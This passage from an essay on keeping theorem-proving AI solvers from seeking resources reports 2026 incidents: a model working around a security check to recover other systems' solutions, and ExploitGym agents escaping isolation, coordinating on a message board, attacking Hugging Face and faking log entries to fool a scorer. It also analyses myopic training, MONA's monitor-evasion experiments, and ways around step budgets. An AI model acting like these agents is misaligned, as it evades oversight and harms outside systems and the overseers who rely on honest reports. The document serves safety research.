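A checker also examines only the proof. If a solver took over an idle server while searching for a proof, or killed its neighbours' processes as the Mythos 5 agents did, the checker would accept the same file, because a proof's validity does not depend on how the solver obtained it.

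### A correct disproof from a model that misbehaved elsewhere

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to noze, OpenAI first sent the argument privately to independent mathematicians, who wrote a 19-page companion paper. *Aleph Prover Formalized Planar Unit Problem Disprove*, published by the company Logical Intelligence about a week after the announcement, says that the company's own AI system had since verified the disproof in Lean.

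Two months later, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that this model had misbehaved during limited internal use, on tasks unrelated to the conjecture.

One task was a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model was told to post its results only on the company's internal Slack, but the benchmark's instructions were to submit them publicly on GitHub. The model followed the benchmark's instructions, spent an hour getting past the restrictions on outside access, and posted its results. Earlier models had given up on that part. This looks more like a persistent effort to follow the wrong instructions than an attempt to win over an evaluator.

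In the other case, which is closer to the argument, the model noticed while working on a problem that other systems had submitted successful solutions privately, and it tried to recover them from the evaluation system. When a security check stopped it, it worked around the check and said openly that it was doing so. A copied solution can earn a good verdict even though the solver has solved nothing. A proof checker would not prevent this, because a copied proof is as valid as an original one.

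OpenAI paused access to the model, added monitoring that reviews a whole run instead of single actions, and reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after restoring limited access.

### Agents that tried to fool a scorer

A much larger incident occurred that July in a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string of characters as proof. OpenAI meant to isolate the tens of thousands of agents it launched from each other and from the internet. Many got past those restrictions, communicated through an improvised message board, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

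Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research investigated on OpenAI's premises. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they estimate that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack.

Difficulty was a major factor. OpenAI's technical report on the incident found that 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. This is an extreme case of the pattern that the earlier model of difficulty and pressure predicts, because many of the unsolved tasks were probably impossible.

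Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by the test's creators that 30 to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited through the intended weakness, which is more than the 22% of tasks that nobody had solved. If both figures are right, and the estimate applies to tasks as well as programs, models have produced correct answers to some tasks that had no intended solution.

Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were more likely to probe their surroundings and join the board. They had more time to run out of legitimate ideas and more chances to come across the board, and either would produce this trend.

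OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions online, but Wijk and colleagues found that they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how their work would be scored. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce the correct string for any task without breaking into anything. They did not just submit the strings, because they believed an automated scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify any agent that had not used the specified weakness. No such scorer existed, and the strings alone would have earned them full marks.

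The agents' efforts to influence the evaluator therefore depended on what they believed about it. When they believed scoring was strict, they put much more effort into appearing to have used the assigned method. They did not return to the method itself, which many had concluded could not work. A stricter evaluator removes some ways to cheat, but if the task is impossible, an agent seeking a favorable verdict has no honest way to get one.

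Some agents tried to mislead the scorer by tampering with records of their own actions. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found faked entries in about 7% of the transcripts they studied, all of them small and obvious experiments, and could not rule out subtler ones. The two findings are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different records. Both say the agents almost always targeted the automated scorer and showed little or no sign of trying to fool human reviewers.

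These agents cooperated, whereas the Mythos 5 agents in the mathematics workspace fought over computing time. The difference may be that computing time used by one agent is unavailable to the others, while a trick for fooling a scorer still works after an agent shares it, so hundreds of agents could gain from the same discovery.

Self-interest does not fully explain the cooperation. Some agents risked ruining their own tasks by running experiments to gather information for the rest. A few of them thought they had already disqualified themselves and so had little to lose, but an agent that cared only about its own verdict would still have had no reason to help. Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined the attack partly because they were generally inclined to help their peers, even though they recognised that the attack was out of scope and unethical.

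OpenAI's review of earlier training suggests that the cheating arose because training rewarded it, which is an example of the Selection premise. One agent had to recreate a software library without access to the original. It got hold of the original and copied it, and training rewarded the result. Cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident.

The test was unusually favourable to such behaviour. It was a hacking test, so the agents had the skills and instructions to break into software. OpenAI had switched off safeguards that it uses in its products to measure the models' full ability, and the main model was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. The independent account is also limited, because the investigators had six days and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although agents running that model had taken part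 in the attack.

In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that agents' tendency to compromise outside systems could fall to less than 1% of its baseline rate when they ran with the software and instructions used in Codex, its coding product. Those instructions encourage agents to stay within bounds. This large drop suggests that the behaviour depended heavily on the setting. Højmark and colleagues' results leave open a more worrying explanation. An instruction to stay within bounds also indicates what an evaluator will penalise, so a verdict-directed agent would follow it for as long as it expected somebody to check. A low rate per agent is also less reassuring when tens of thousands run at once, because a single agent set up the main message board and hundreds of others then found it.

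## Myopic search: rewarding only the current answer

Taking over a second computer usually requires effort from a solver now and helps it later. The same is true of most ways to influence an evaluator. A solver that gave no weight to later benefits would have no reason to make that effort. Researchers call such a system myopic, and some have proposed myopia as a way to get answers from very capable machines without giving them a reason to seek power.

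### Three senses of myopia

Reinforcement learning normally trains a system to maximise its total reward over an episode, the stretch of activity over which rewards are added up. If the rewards at successive steps are r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, the target at the first step is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + ..., where γ (gamma) is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count. Developers can make training count fewer future rewards by setting γ to 0, which leaves only r₁, or by ending the episode sooner. This feature of the training procedure is called myopic reward.

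A myopic system chooses its outputs only for their effect on reward in the current step or episode. Developers hope that myopic reward will produce such a system, but the reward alone does not guarantee it.

People also call a system "myopic" if it ignores certain causal paths to its reward, however short those paths are. For example, a solver might try to write a proof that passes while ignoring that it could also pass by persuading the referee. It could still plan months ahead along the paths it does consider.

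### When extra machines pay for themselves

Suppose an episode lasts m steps. A solver can work on its problem throughout, or it can spend the first t steps obtaining machines that make it k times as fast. Working throughout gets m units of work done, and obtaining the machines first gets k(m − t) done. Obtaining the machines therefore gets more done only if k(m − t) > m, that is, if the episode is longer than kt/(k − 1) steps.

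With t = 30 and k = 10, the solver does more work with the machines than without them if the episode lasts at least 34 steps. In 33 steps it would do 30 units with them and 33 without, and in 34 steps it would do 40 with them and 34 without.

| Steps needed to obtain the machines | Shortest episode in which they pay if they double the solver's speed | Shortest episode in which they pay if they make it ten times as fast |
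|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 30 | 61 | 34 |
| 1,000 | 2,001 | 1,112 |

If an episode lasts 50 steps, the solver has no reason to start a plan that takes 1,000, however fast the machines are. But it can still have a reason to get another machine if that takes only one command. Myopia is therefore a good defence against the Riemann hypothesis catastrophe as people usually tell it, because dismantling a planet takes a long time, but a poor one against what the Mythos 5 mathematics agents did, because killing another program's process takes a moment.

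The formula includes only the amount of work done. In the earlier exponential model, more work always raises the chance of a proof, so the same cut-off applies to easy and hard problems. A risk of being stopped would push the cut-off higher. Short episodes can also give the solver a new incentive to delay the end of the episode if any of its outputs can do so, so something outside its control has to fix the length.

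### An operator in a sealed room

One design tries to ensure that anything the AI could acquire in the outside world would come too late to increase the reward it is maximising. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) call it Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI) in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*. Its computer is in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step, BoMAI prints text on a screen, and the operator enters a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. BoMAI chooses its text to maximise reward in the current episode only.

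The room has one door, and when the operator presses the button to open it, the episode ends before the door opens and BoMAI gets 0 for any remaining steps. Nothing BoMAI does can affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then the reward it maximizes is already fixed. A plan to seize a data centre would earn it no extra reward, even if the plan was sure to work. In terms of the formula, the room makes t at least as long as m for everything outside the door.

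This depends on the room keeping information in. Cohen and colleagues sketch a room that they think a nation or a large company could afford. The operator sits in a glass box inside two concrete boxes, with a near-vacuum around the glass and another between the concrete walls. The operator types by blocking laser beams, and the computer is set into a wall so that the operator can see the screen but can't take the machine apart. If the pressure in either vacuum rises, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole structure. They think the operator's job would be less dangerous than a coal miner's or an astronaut's.

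BoMAI would also be capable, at least in theory. In some episodes it lets a human mentor choose its outputs, and it does this more often when it expects to learn more. Cohen and colleagues prove that the chance of deferring to the mentor falls towards zero, and that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would.

### The memory assumption

BoMAI has to learn how its world works, and it could learn something dangerous. The reward that the operator enters is stored in the computer's memory. As long as nobody has tampered with that memory, the theory "my reward is what the operator enters" makes exactly the same predictions as "my reward is what the computer has stored". If BoMAI adopted the second theory, the outside world would matter to it, and it might try to trick the operator into starting a process, after leaving the room, that later changes the stored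 number.

Cohen and colleagues respond by making BoMAI prefer world-models that need little memory. Each candidate model is a program with a fixed number of memory cells, ℓ, for predicting events during an episode, and unlimited memory for computing what happens between episodes. BoMAI's initial confidence in a model is proportional to β^ℓ, where β (beta) is between 0 and 1. Ten extra cells reduce that confidence by a factor of about 1,000 if β is 0.5, or ten billion if β is 0.1. The penalty should favour models in which the outside world does not change during an episode, because they need memory only for events in the room.

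A world-model counts as benign if the rewards in it do not depend on outside events caused by the current episode's actions. The main safety theorem for BoMAI is that, as β approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI always plans with a benign model from some episode onwards approaches 1. The theorem assumes that any non-benign model accurate enough not to be ruled out by the evidence needs more memory than a perfectly accurate one.

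The evidence for this assumption is thin, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. For ten simulated control tasks from a public leaderboard, they compared the size of each task with the size of the smallest neural network that did better than average on it. Larger tasks mostly needed larger networks. But two versions of the same walking task had 24 dimensions each, and one needed a network layer four times as wide as the other, so difficulty matters too. They also didn't compare a world with the same world plus something added, which is the comparison the assumption is about.

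The theorem also doesn't establish when BoMAI becomes safe. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that it would soon learn that an open door means no more reward, well before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. That seems likely for a system that starts out knowing nothing, but less likely for one built from a language model, which has learned a great deal about the outside world before its first episode.

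### Where the agent's own computer fits in

The proof assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer running the algorithm. Cohen and colleagues point out that all results in computer science assume this, but here the possibility of tampering is part of the question. Their definition of a benign model rules out rewards that depend on the outside world, but not rewards that depend on the computer in the wall. The physical design has to protect that computer, with help from a formally verified operating system, meaning one proved to behave as specified.

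BoMAI also has no use for a faster computer, because by definition it finds the best plan, however much calculation that takes. It would have to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives, and Cohen and colleagues call it "wildly intractable". Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model also left out the agent's need for computing power.

Planning would be hard for a practical approximation of BoMAI, and extra computing power would help it within the episode. The sealed room would keep it away from other people's machines, and its text-only outputs would prevent it from running commands on its own, so together these safeguards remove Reach. Myopia covers whatever the operator might do for the system after leaving, which the room cannot control.

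BoMAI can still influence the operator. It has an incentive to be convincing, and correctness helps only as far as the operator can recognise it. It could even threaten to cause harm outside unless the operator gives it a high reward. Cohen and colleagues think this is not very dangerous, because BoMAI could carry out the threat only through the operator, who could defeat it by going home and doing nothing. They also say that an automatic system could give the rewards for simple tasks. A proof checker would be a natural choice for theorems, and threats would not affect it.

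### Ignoring a path to reward

*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021), a later version of the work, adds two variants that aim for correct answers and not merely convincing ones. In one, two myopic agents in the room argue opposite sides of a yes-or-no question. The operator decides who wins, and both lose if the door opens early. This setup is meant to make false arguments harder to sustain, since an intelligent opponent is looking for holes in them.

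The other variant is meant to make the operator better at prediction. At the end of each episode, the operator reads a description of a possible event and enters a probability that it will happen. The system's score is the logarithm of the probability the operator gave to the actual outcome. If the operator says 90%, the score is about −0.1 if the event happens and −2.3 if it doesn't.

An obvious way to cheat would be to make the predicted event happen. The system learns from a log how past events turned out, and Cohen and colleagues have it predict the rest of the log as if its own actions had no effect on it. It therefore never acts in order to rig the outcome, because that is impossible in its model. The system is myopic in that it ignores the path from its actions to the outcome, even though an outcome months away still counts towards its score.

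Closing that path still leaves others. Cohen and colleagues note that, without the box, the same system would have an incentive to gain power and replace the operator with something better at prediction.

Stuart Armstrong's counterfactual oracle is a question-answering machine whose reward does not depend on how its answer affects readers. Before anyone can read an answer, a random device decides whether anybody will. If nobody will, an automatic process later grades the answer and gives the reward. Otherwise, the reward is a fixed amount, whatever the answer. The oracle therefore maximizes its expected reward by giving the answer that would score highest if nobody read it.

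A counterfactual oracle is useful when predictions can be self-fulfilling. An ordinary oracle rewarded for accuracy might predict that a share price will rise because publishing the prediction would push the price up. The counterfactual oracle gains nothing from doing this, because it is rewarded only in cases where nobody sees its prediction.

Self-fulfilling answers are not the problem in mathematics, because reading a proof does not make its theorem true. The design would still remove the incentive to write a proof that flatters or misleads a human reader. A proof checker could grade the unread answers, but more computing power or a way of fooling the checker would raise their grades too. If the oracle can also run commands, those have effects whether or not anyone reads its proof. The design also gives up most of the training signal. If one answer in 100 goes unread, 10,000 questions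 yield only 100 useful grades.

### Approving each step in advance

A solver that optimises only one step ahead will do badly on a long proof unless something else identifies the promising steps. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) leave this to an overseer in *MONA* (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval). At each step, the system maximises only its immediate reward plus an approval score, which is the overseer's estimate of how much the step will help later.

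The invented solver does better if it first sends a command for a second computer, so ordinary reinforcement learning would strengthen the command. In MONA, only the overseer's opinion of the command counts. Training will discourage the command if the overseer sees no good reason for it, even though it works, and will encourage it if the overseer thinks a second computer is a good idea. MONA can therefore still encourage the solver to seek resources, but only through steps that look good to the overseer.

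Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control any state or reward after the current step. It still has an incentive to control the current step's approval, for instance by misleading the overseer about what the step will do.

Three experiments compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning, giving both methods the same scores. In one, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program, which earned reward for passing those tests. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not thoroughness. After about 500 training steps, the model with ordinary training was writing the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. The MONA model wrote a program that sorted the list. This model earned less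 reward in training but did better on good hidden tests.

The other language-model experiment was about hiding information from a monitor. The model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application from the summary alone. In the invented data, the correct decision matched the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and their nationality every time. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4. The model given ordinary training beat that score by learning to describe English applicants more negatively than Welsh ones with the same finances, and the monitor did not detect this. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality on the form did not change its decisions.

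In the remaining experiment, a simple grid game, the researchers varied how far ahead the training looked. An agent earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole, but a camera ended the game when it saw a box go in. If the agent first blocked the camera with one of its two boxes, it could score with both. Agents that looked far enough ahead learned to block the camera, but the one-step agent did not. When blocking the camera took more boxes, and so more steps, the researchers could let the agent look further ahead without it learning to do so. This matches the formula for extra machines, which predicts that a slower scheme needs a longer horizon.

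The gridworld also gives some evidence that MONA changes the agent's incentives and does not merely keep it from discovering the trick. When the researchers started with an agent that always blocked the camera, training with MONA made it stop.

Approval has to come from foresight, because an overseer who waits to see whether a step works before approving it recreates ordinary reinforcement learning. In a further loan experiment, the researchers based the approval score on the decision that a separate, unchanging model made after reading the summary. The model in training soon learned to convey the nationality through the tone of its summaries, so the cheating returned.

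MONA also can't prevent cheating that takes only one step. In the programming experiment, a model could still write a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues advise keeping each step smaller than the smallest one that could do unacceptable harm. That is difficult for a solver with a command line, because a single command can start a long program.

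### When myopic reward does not produce a myopic system

MONA removes a reason for training to favour long-term schemes. Farquhar and colleagues add that this doesn't guarantee a system without them, because a model may act on a character it acquired elsewhere in training. Myopic reward may also do little to remove a long-term aim that is already there. Suppose a solver spends one step in 50 on something that will help only in later episodes. If success is proportional to work done on the current task, it succeeds 2% less often. When developers train on successful runs, the ratio of runs with the habit to runs without it falls by 2% a round, so it takes about 34 rounds to halve. If the habit doesn't reduce success in the current episode, the reward does not discourage it at all.

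Training can also create far-sighted behaviour even when the reward depends only on the present. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* with a game based on the prisoner's dilemma, in which a learner plays against its own previous move.

| | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
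| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more at once but loses a full point on the next move. A learner with γ set to 0 should therefore always defect, earning −0.5 a move, although constant cooperation would earn 0. Cooperation is the warning sign here, although it is normally the good outcome in this kind of game, because it means the learner is giving up points now for a later benefit, as a solver does when it stops work to obtain another computer.

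Simple learners nearly always defected, as intended. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a common method that runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often cooperated, even though each still had γ set to 0.

Selection could do this by copying the learners that score highest. Suppose one of 20 learners happens to cooperate, and so outscores the others. If a copy of each of the top four learners replaces one of the bottom four every round, the number of cooperators goes from 1 to 2, 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20. All of them cooperate after six rounds, unless their own learning pushes them back towards defecting.

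The same behavior can arise without selection over longer periods. Krueger and colleagues also tried Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's reward, with no population and with γ set to 0 so that only immediate reward counted. In three of five runs, the learner kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. Because it usually repeated its last move, it mostly cooperated after cooperating, when the reward was 0, and mostly defected after defecting, when the reward was −0.5. Cooperation could therefore look about as good as defection.

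They found a partial remedy, called context swapping, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the game so that the benefit of one learner's cooperation goes to whichever learner arrives next. This brought cooperation down to nearly its original level in most versions of the game, but it still reached as much as 20% with ten learners and selection after every move.

The remedy did not work well in a more realistic simulation of a news recommender. The recommender's goal was to predict which articles users would click, but its recommendations could also change users' interests and drive some users away. Population-based training made it more accurate sooner and also changed its users more. The extra change appeared only among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that less accurate ones could not exploit their influence on users.

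These were tiny systems, and the learner in the prisoner's dilemma had a single adjustable number. The results show that γ = 0 is not enough to guarantee myopia, but they can't show how often large models would fail the same way. But the mechanism could easily arise in ordinary development. If a company trains 20 theorem provers on one-day episodes and keeps the one that has proved the most theorems after a month, it is selecting for performance over a month.

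### Short training and long-running models

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of MONA, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in June 2026 that companies were running reinforcement learning over periods of a week at most. He therefore expected models to learn to pursue short-term reward rather than develop the ambitious long-term goals that power-seeking requires.

The formula supports part of this. In a week-long episode, machines that make a solver ten times as fast are worth obtaining only if doing so takes less than 6.3 days. A year-long plan to build influence earns no reward before the week ends, so reward within the episode does not favour it. But a week is long enough to take over a server, and the incidents described earlier mostly involved hours or less. They fit Shah's picture of models that grab short-term reward, and they show that such models can still break into other people's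 computers.

OpenAI's July 2026 account of long-running models describes systems that act on their own for hours, days or even weeks. This is how long a model may work once it is in use, which can be longer than any episode in its training. The account therefore does not contradict Shah, since it is not evidence that OpenAI trains over longer periods.

The difference between training time and working time raises a problem for Shah's argument. Suppose a solver has learned to find proofs in week-long episodes and is then given a problem with no deadline. If it learned to care about reward before the end of the week, it may have little interest in slower plans. But training on short episodes equally rewards simply wanting the proof, and that aim has no one-week limit, so a solver that learned it would have reason to consider slower plans. An aim of grabbing reward also fits poorly with the behavior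 of the ExploitGym agents that risked their own tasks to help the others.

Shah's argument also depends on industry practice, which could change. Companies want models that can handle longer projects, and training on longer episodes is one way to get them.

### Problems that take weeks

The formula for extra machines applies equally to honest work. Suppose a mathematician's best plan is to spend ten days developing a method that will make the rest of the project ten times as fast. This saves time only if the project would otherwise take more than about 11 days. A solver on one-day episodes has no reason to develop the method, just as it has no reason to spend ten days getting hold of a supercomputer, because the time horizon rules out both in the same way.

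The work on the Riemann hypothesis took about six weeks, which would be 42 one-day episodes. Someone would have to decide how much to reward each day's work, including days spent only on preparation. The alternative with BoMAI would be a single episode that kept the operator in a sealed room for six weeks. Shorter visits are possible because BoMAI remembers earlier episodes, but it has no reason to leave helpful notes for the next one unless the operator rewards the notes themselves.

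MONA can treat the method and the supercomputer differently, because an overseer can approve of one and not the other. Farquhar and colleagues prove that with perfect approval scores, MONA would find the best possible strategy. If the scores reflect how well an expert would do after each step, MONA would do at least as well as the expert. It has difficulty with good steps that no expert would recognise. Their example is Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in a 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol. The move looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer scoring it in advance would probably have marked it down. The same could happen to an equally surprising idea in mathematics.

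This drawback is harder to accept in formal tasks, because MONA is most valuable when people can't trust the grade for the outcome, and a proof checker's verdict is about as trustworthy as grades get. A developer who wants the best mathematics will therefore prefer to reward finished proofs. But the checker examines only the proof, so that reward also reinforces any theft of computing power that helped produce it. The developer could reward the mathematics by its outcome and judge commands only by an overseer's approval, but would then have to keep the reward for the proof from also reinforcing the commands.

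Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of early 2025. They thought developers could probably still detect and correct cheating before it did catastrophic harm, and recommended better monitoring first. The events of 2026 weaken that advice, since Anthropic's monitoring missed models that had hacked real websites during its tests.

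## Bounded search: fixed budgets, limited optimisation and answer-only solvers

Myopic training limits how far ahead a solver looks. Developers can also bound the search before it starts, by capping the steps, time or computing power the solver may use, or by limiting how hard it optimises. A stricter option is to allow the solver to output only candidate proofs. None of these bounds requires short episodes, so all could in principle apply to a problem that takes six weeks.

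### Caps on steps and caps on time

Suppose a solver may test at most a million proof steps, and its computer tests a thousand a second. It finishes in about 17 minutes. A computer ten times as fast would finish in under two minutes, but it would test the same million steps and have the same chance of finding a proof.

Now suppose the solver has a limit of 17 minutes but no limit on the number of steps it tests. The faster computer tests ten million steps in that time. If each step has a one-in-ten-million chance of completing a proof, using the faster computer raises the chance of success from 9.5% to 63%.

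A step cap therefore removes Dependence, at least for speed and time, because neither affects the result any more. A time cap leaves Dependence in place and even makes a faster computer more attractive, because speed becomes the only way to fit in more work.

Developers use both kinds. Scientific American reported that an experimental OpenAI system worked on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems in two sessions of four and a half hours, the same as the student contestants. This time limit, though tight for a student, restricts a computer very little unless somebody also fixes the number of processors.

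*Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) describes a theorem prover with a budget of 28 tool calls and about 64,000 tokens. One of its tools runs Python programs, and a single call could test ten cases or ten billion, so the budget limits the total computation only if each call is also limited. If that limit is a timer, a faster computer can still do more in each call.

A budget in money falls between the two. In *AutoformBench*, Arnal, Rammal and colleagues (2026) gave nine leading models 341 theorems to prove in Lean, with up to $200 for each. They calculated the cost from the number of tokens and the public price per token, so a solver benefits from cheaper tokens but not from faster chips. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which has very low prices, solved 180 of the problems, and the much more expensive Claude Fable 5 solved 181. The budget covers only the model's tokens, so a solver could save money by shifting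 work from its own reasoning to programs that run in Lean.

The same experiment gives some idea of what a solver would gain by exceeding its budget. Arnal and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol three times on a set of 72 problems. It solved 43 or 44 problems in each run, and 45 different problems across the three runs. If the problems had been equally hard and the runs independent, a 61% success rate per run should have led to about 68 problems being solved at least once. Instead, the model solved nearly every problem either in all three runs or in none.

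This weakens Advantage, because three times the computing led to only one or two more solved problems. But that result applies only to fresh attempts, and continuing an old one can help much more. When a conversation grew too long for a model to process, the software replaced it with a summary, and the model carried on from its saved files. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 101 of its 180 problems after the first such summary, while GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model tested, solved all 281 of its problems before needing one. The same cap may therefore severely limit one solver and make no difference to another.

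### Limits, costs and instructions

Developers can impose the same number, say a million steps, in three ways.

An external limit is a separate program that stops the solver after a million steps. If no output of the solver can change that program, the limit denies Reach. It works whatever the solver's aims are, and however much the solver would gain from one more step.

A penalty inside the objective subtracts something for each step, so it acts on Advantage. The solver can still take more steps, and will do so whenever their benefit exceeds the penalty. Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that optimising harder should make a system safer if its objective covers a limited task and penalises both computing and side effects on people. Strong optimisation then removes abilities and plans that don't serve the task, because having them incurs a penalty. The usual worry that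 powerful optimisation is dangerous applies, on his account, to open-ended objectives that ignore the use of resources. Developers can set the penalty on computing at whatever level shapes the system best, even if that differs from the market price.

Instructing the solver to stop after a million steps does not by itself make any of the premises false. The instruction works if training has produced a solver that follows instructions even when breaking them would help, so its success depends on Selection. This approach can help. OpenAI's agents broke into outside systems far less often when they ran with the software and instructions of its coding product. But developers who need to be sure usually don't rely on instructions alone.

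Arnal and colleagues instructed each model in its prompt not to change the theorem, add axioms or bypass proof checking. They also gave it a disposable copy of the workspace with no network connection. At the end of a run, they sent only the model's Lean files to the grader and discarded its other changes. The grader put the files into a fresh copy of the original workspace and checked that they proved exactly the original statements. The researchers considered this necessary because a model that knows Lean well can use special keywords to redefine the objects in a theorem and make it trivial. The instruction may have reduced attempts to cheat, but the scores did not depend on the models obeying it.

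### When the solver can change the counter

A step cap removes the benefit of a faster computer, but it makes success depend on a physical step counter. A solver that has used its million steps without success would gain as much from resetting the counter nine times as it would have gained, without the cap, from ten times the computing. If the counter is a number in a file that the solver can edit, the cap has only changed what is worth tampering with. Sakana's AI Scientist tried something similar when it edited the time limit in its own experiment script.

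The solver may not need to change the budget figure to exceed it. It can get work done that the counter doesn't measure, for instance by starting a second program or asking another model for help. In one comparison, Arnal and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5 inside Claude Code with its command line, web access and ability to start further agents turned off. Those three features are also the obvious ways around a budget.

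It is sensible to keep the counter on a different machine from the solver and to count at a point that all the work has to pass through. Token budgets are easier to protect because the company that runs the model counts the tokens on its own servers, so a solver would have to break into those servers to change the total. Because a break-in is possible, external limits deny Reach only to a degree. The ExploitGym agents got past restrictions that OpenAI had meant to be external.

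People can also be part of the counter. If a mathematician extends the budget whenever a run looks promising, a solver can get more computing time by making its run look promising. It may do this honestly, by proving a useful lemma, or by writing an overly optimistic progress report. A budget that nobody can extend prevents this, but it will sometimes stop a search shortly before it would have succeeded.

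### Stopping at good enough

Drexler's argument depends on the objective accounting for everything that matters. If it leaves something out, a strong optimiser will tend to find the omission, just as a solver penalised for using its assigned machine has reason to use an unassigned one. *Mild optimization*, an article from the AI-safety community, therefore recommends optimising less hard. In its example, a machine is asked to paint a car pink. If the machine tries as hard as possible to minimise side effects, it may find a strange plan that scores well because of a small flaw in the formula that measures them. A mild optimiser paints the car, keeps the side effects fairly low, and stops.

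Satisficing, the obvious way to get a mild optimiser, allows any good-enough plan, including drastic ones. Suppose a solver accepts any plan with at least a 95% chance of producing a proof. Working normally gives a 96% chance, and taking over a data centre first gives 99.9%. Both plans pass, and the rule doesn't determine which one the solver picks. If the solver considers ordinary plans first and takes the first that passes, it will work normally.

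On a hard problem this protection disappears. If working normally gives only a 1% chance of success, the drastic plan may be the only one that meets the threshold. Satisficing therefore protects least when the pressure to seek resources is greatest. Lowering the threshold to 1% would help, but the solver would then usually fail.

Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argues that a satisficer may not remain one. A maximiser with the same goal would, on average, achieve at least as much of it. If the satisficer can rewrite its own program, becoming a maximiser may be an easy way to reach its target, because the maximiser could then work out the difficult details.

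Readers objected that a satisficer on course to reach its target has no reason to rewrite itself, and that one falling short could just make the choices a maximiser would make. One reader gave a counterexample to the second claim. A contestant on a game show wants an average of at least nine prizes. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, then ten if she refuses. A satisficer would accept the nine, so before the toss she can expect only 8.5. A maximiser would refuse it and so expects 9. The contestant can therefore reach her target only by becoming someone who would refuse the nine.

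The case is contrived, as the reader admitted, and it assumes that the contestant chooses one move at a time. If she could commit to a whole strategy before the toss, she would plan to refuse the nine and would not need to change herself. Another reply in the same discussion is that trying to take over the world would provoke opposition, so a satisficer might prefer modest requests that people are likely to grant. This is a fair objection to the world takeover scenario, but a weaker one when the satisficer only needs to take over idle servers.

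*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) applies the counting argument of Turner and colleagues to satisficing. In the earlier example, an agent could shut down or enter a room with two places to stay. Suppose the three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0, and a satisficer picks at random among those worth at least 3. Averaged over the six ways of assigning these values, it enters the room two-thirds of the time, as a perfect optimiser does. The paper proves a general version of this result that also covers agents that always choose the worst outcome, which enter the room just as often in this example.

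If an agent that always does as badly as possible also tends to seek power, the result mainly reflects how many outcomes each choice offers, as Thorstad's objections to counting would suggest. It is then weak evidence that limiting how hard an agent optimises does nothing to prevent power-seeking. The data-centre example is a better guide for formal tasks because it uses the solver's actual goal.

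### Picking at random from the top of a trusted list

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a more careful kind of limited optimiser called a quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, for instance the actions a human might take, weighted by how likely each one is. It sorts the actions by expected usefulness, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of these at random, using their original relative weights.

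Suppose the distribution contains a million equally likely actions and q is 0.01. The quantilizer keeps the best 10,000 and picks one at random. Each of those actions now has a one in 10,000 chance of being chosen, up from one in a million, and the rest have no chance. In general, the procedure can multiply an action's probability by at most 1/q, however useful the action is. Taking over a data centre might make a proof certain, but if only one human in a million would do it, a quantilizer with q at 0.01 has at most a one in 10,000 chance of choosing it.

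The same reasoning limits the expected harm. If actions from the trusted distribution do $5 of damage on average, and no action does negative damage, the quantilizer does at most $500 on average. MIRI notes that no other strategy can get better results while guaranteeing an equally low limit of this kind on harm. Quantilizing also addresses Armstrong's problem. Building a maximiser may be a good way to satisfice, but if humans hardly ever do it, a quantilizer will hardly ever do it either.

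So the quantilizer weakens Selection without removing it. The solver is still more likely to choose an action because it is useful, but only by a fixed factor.

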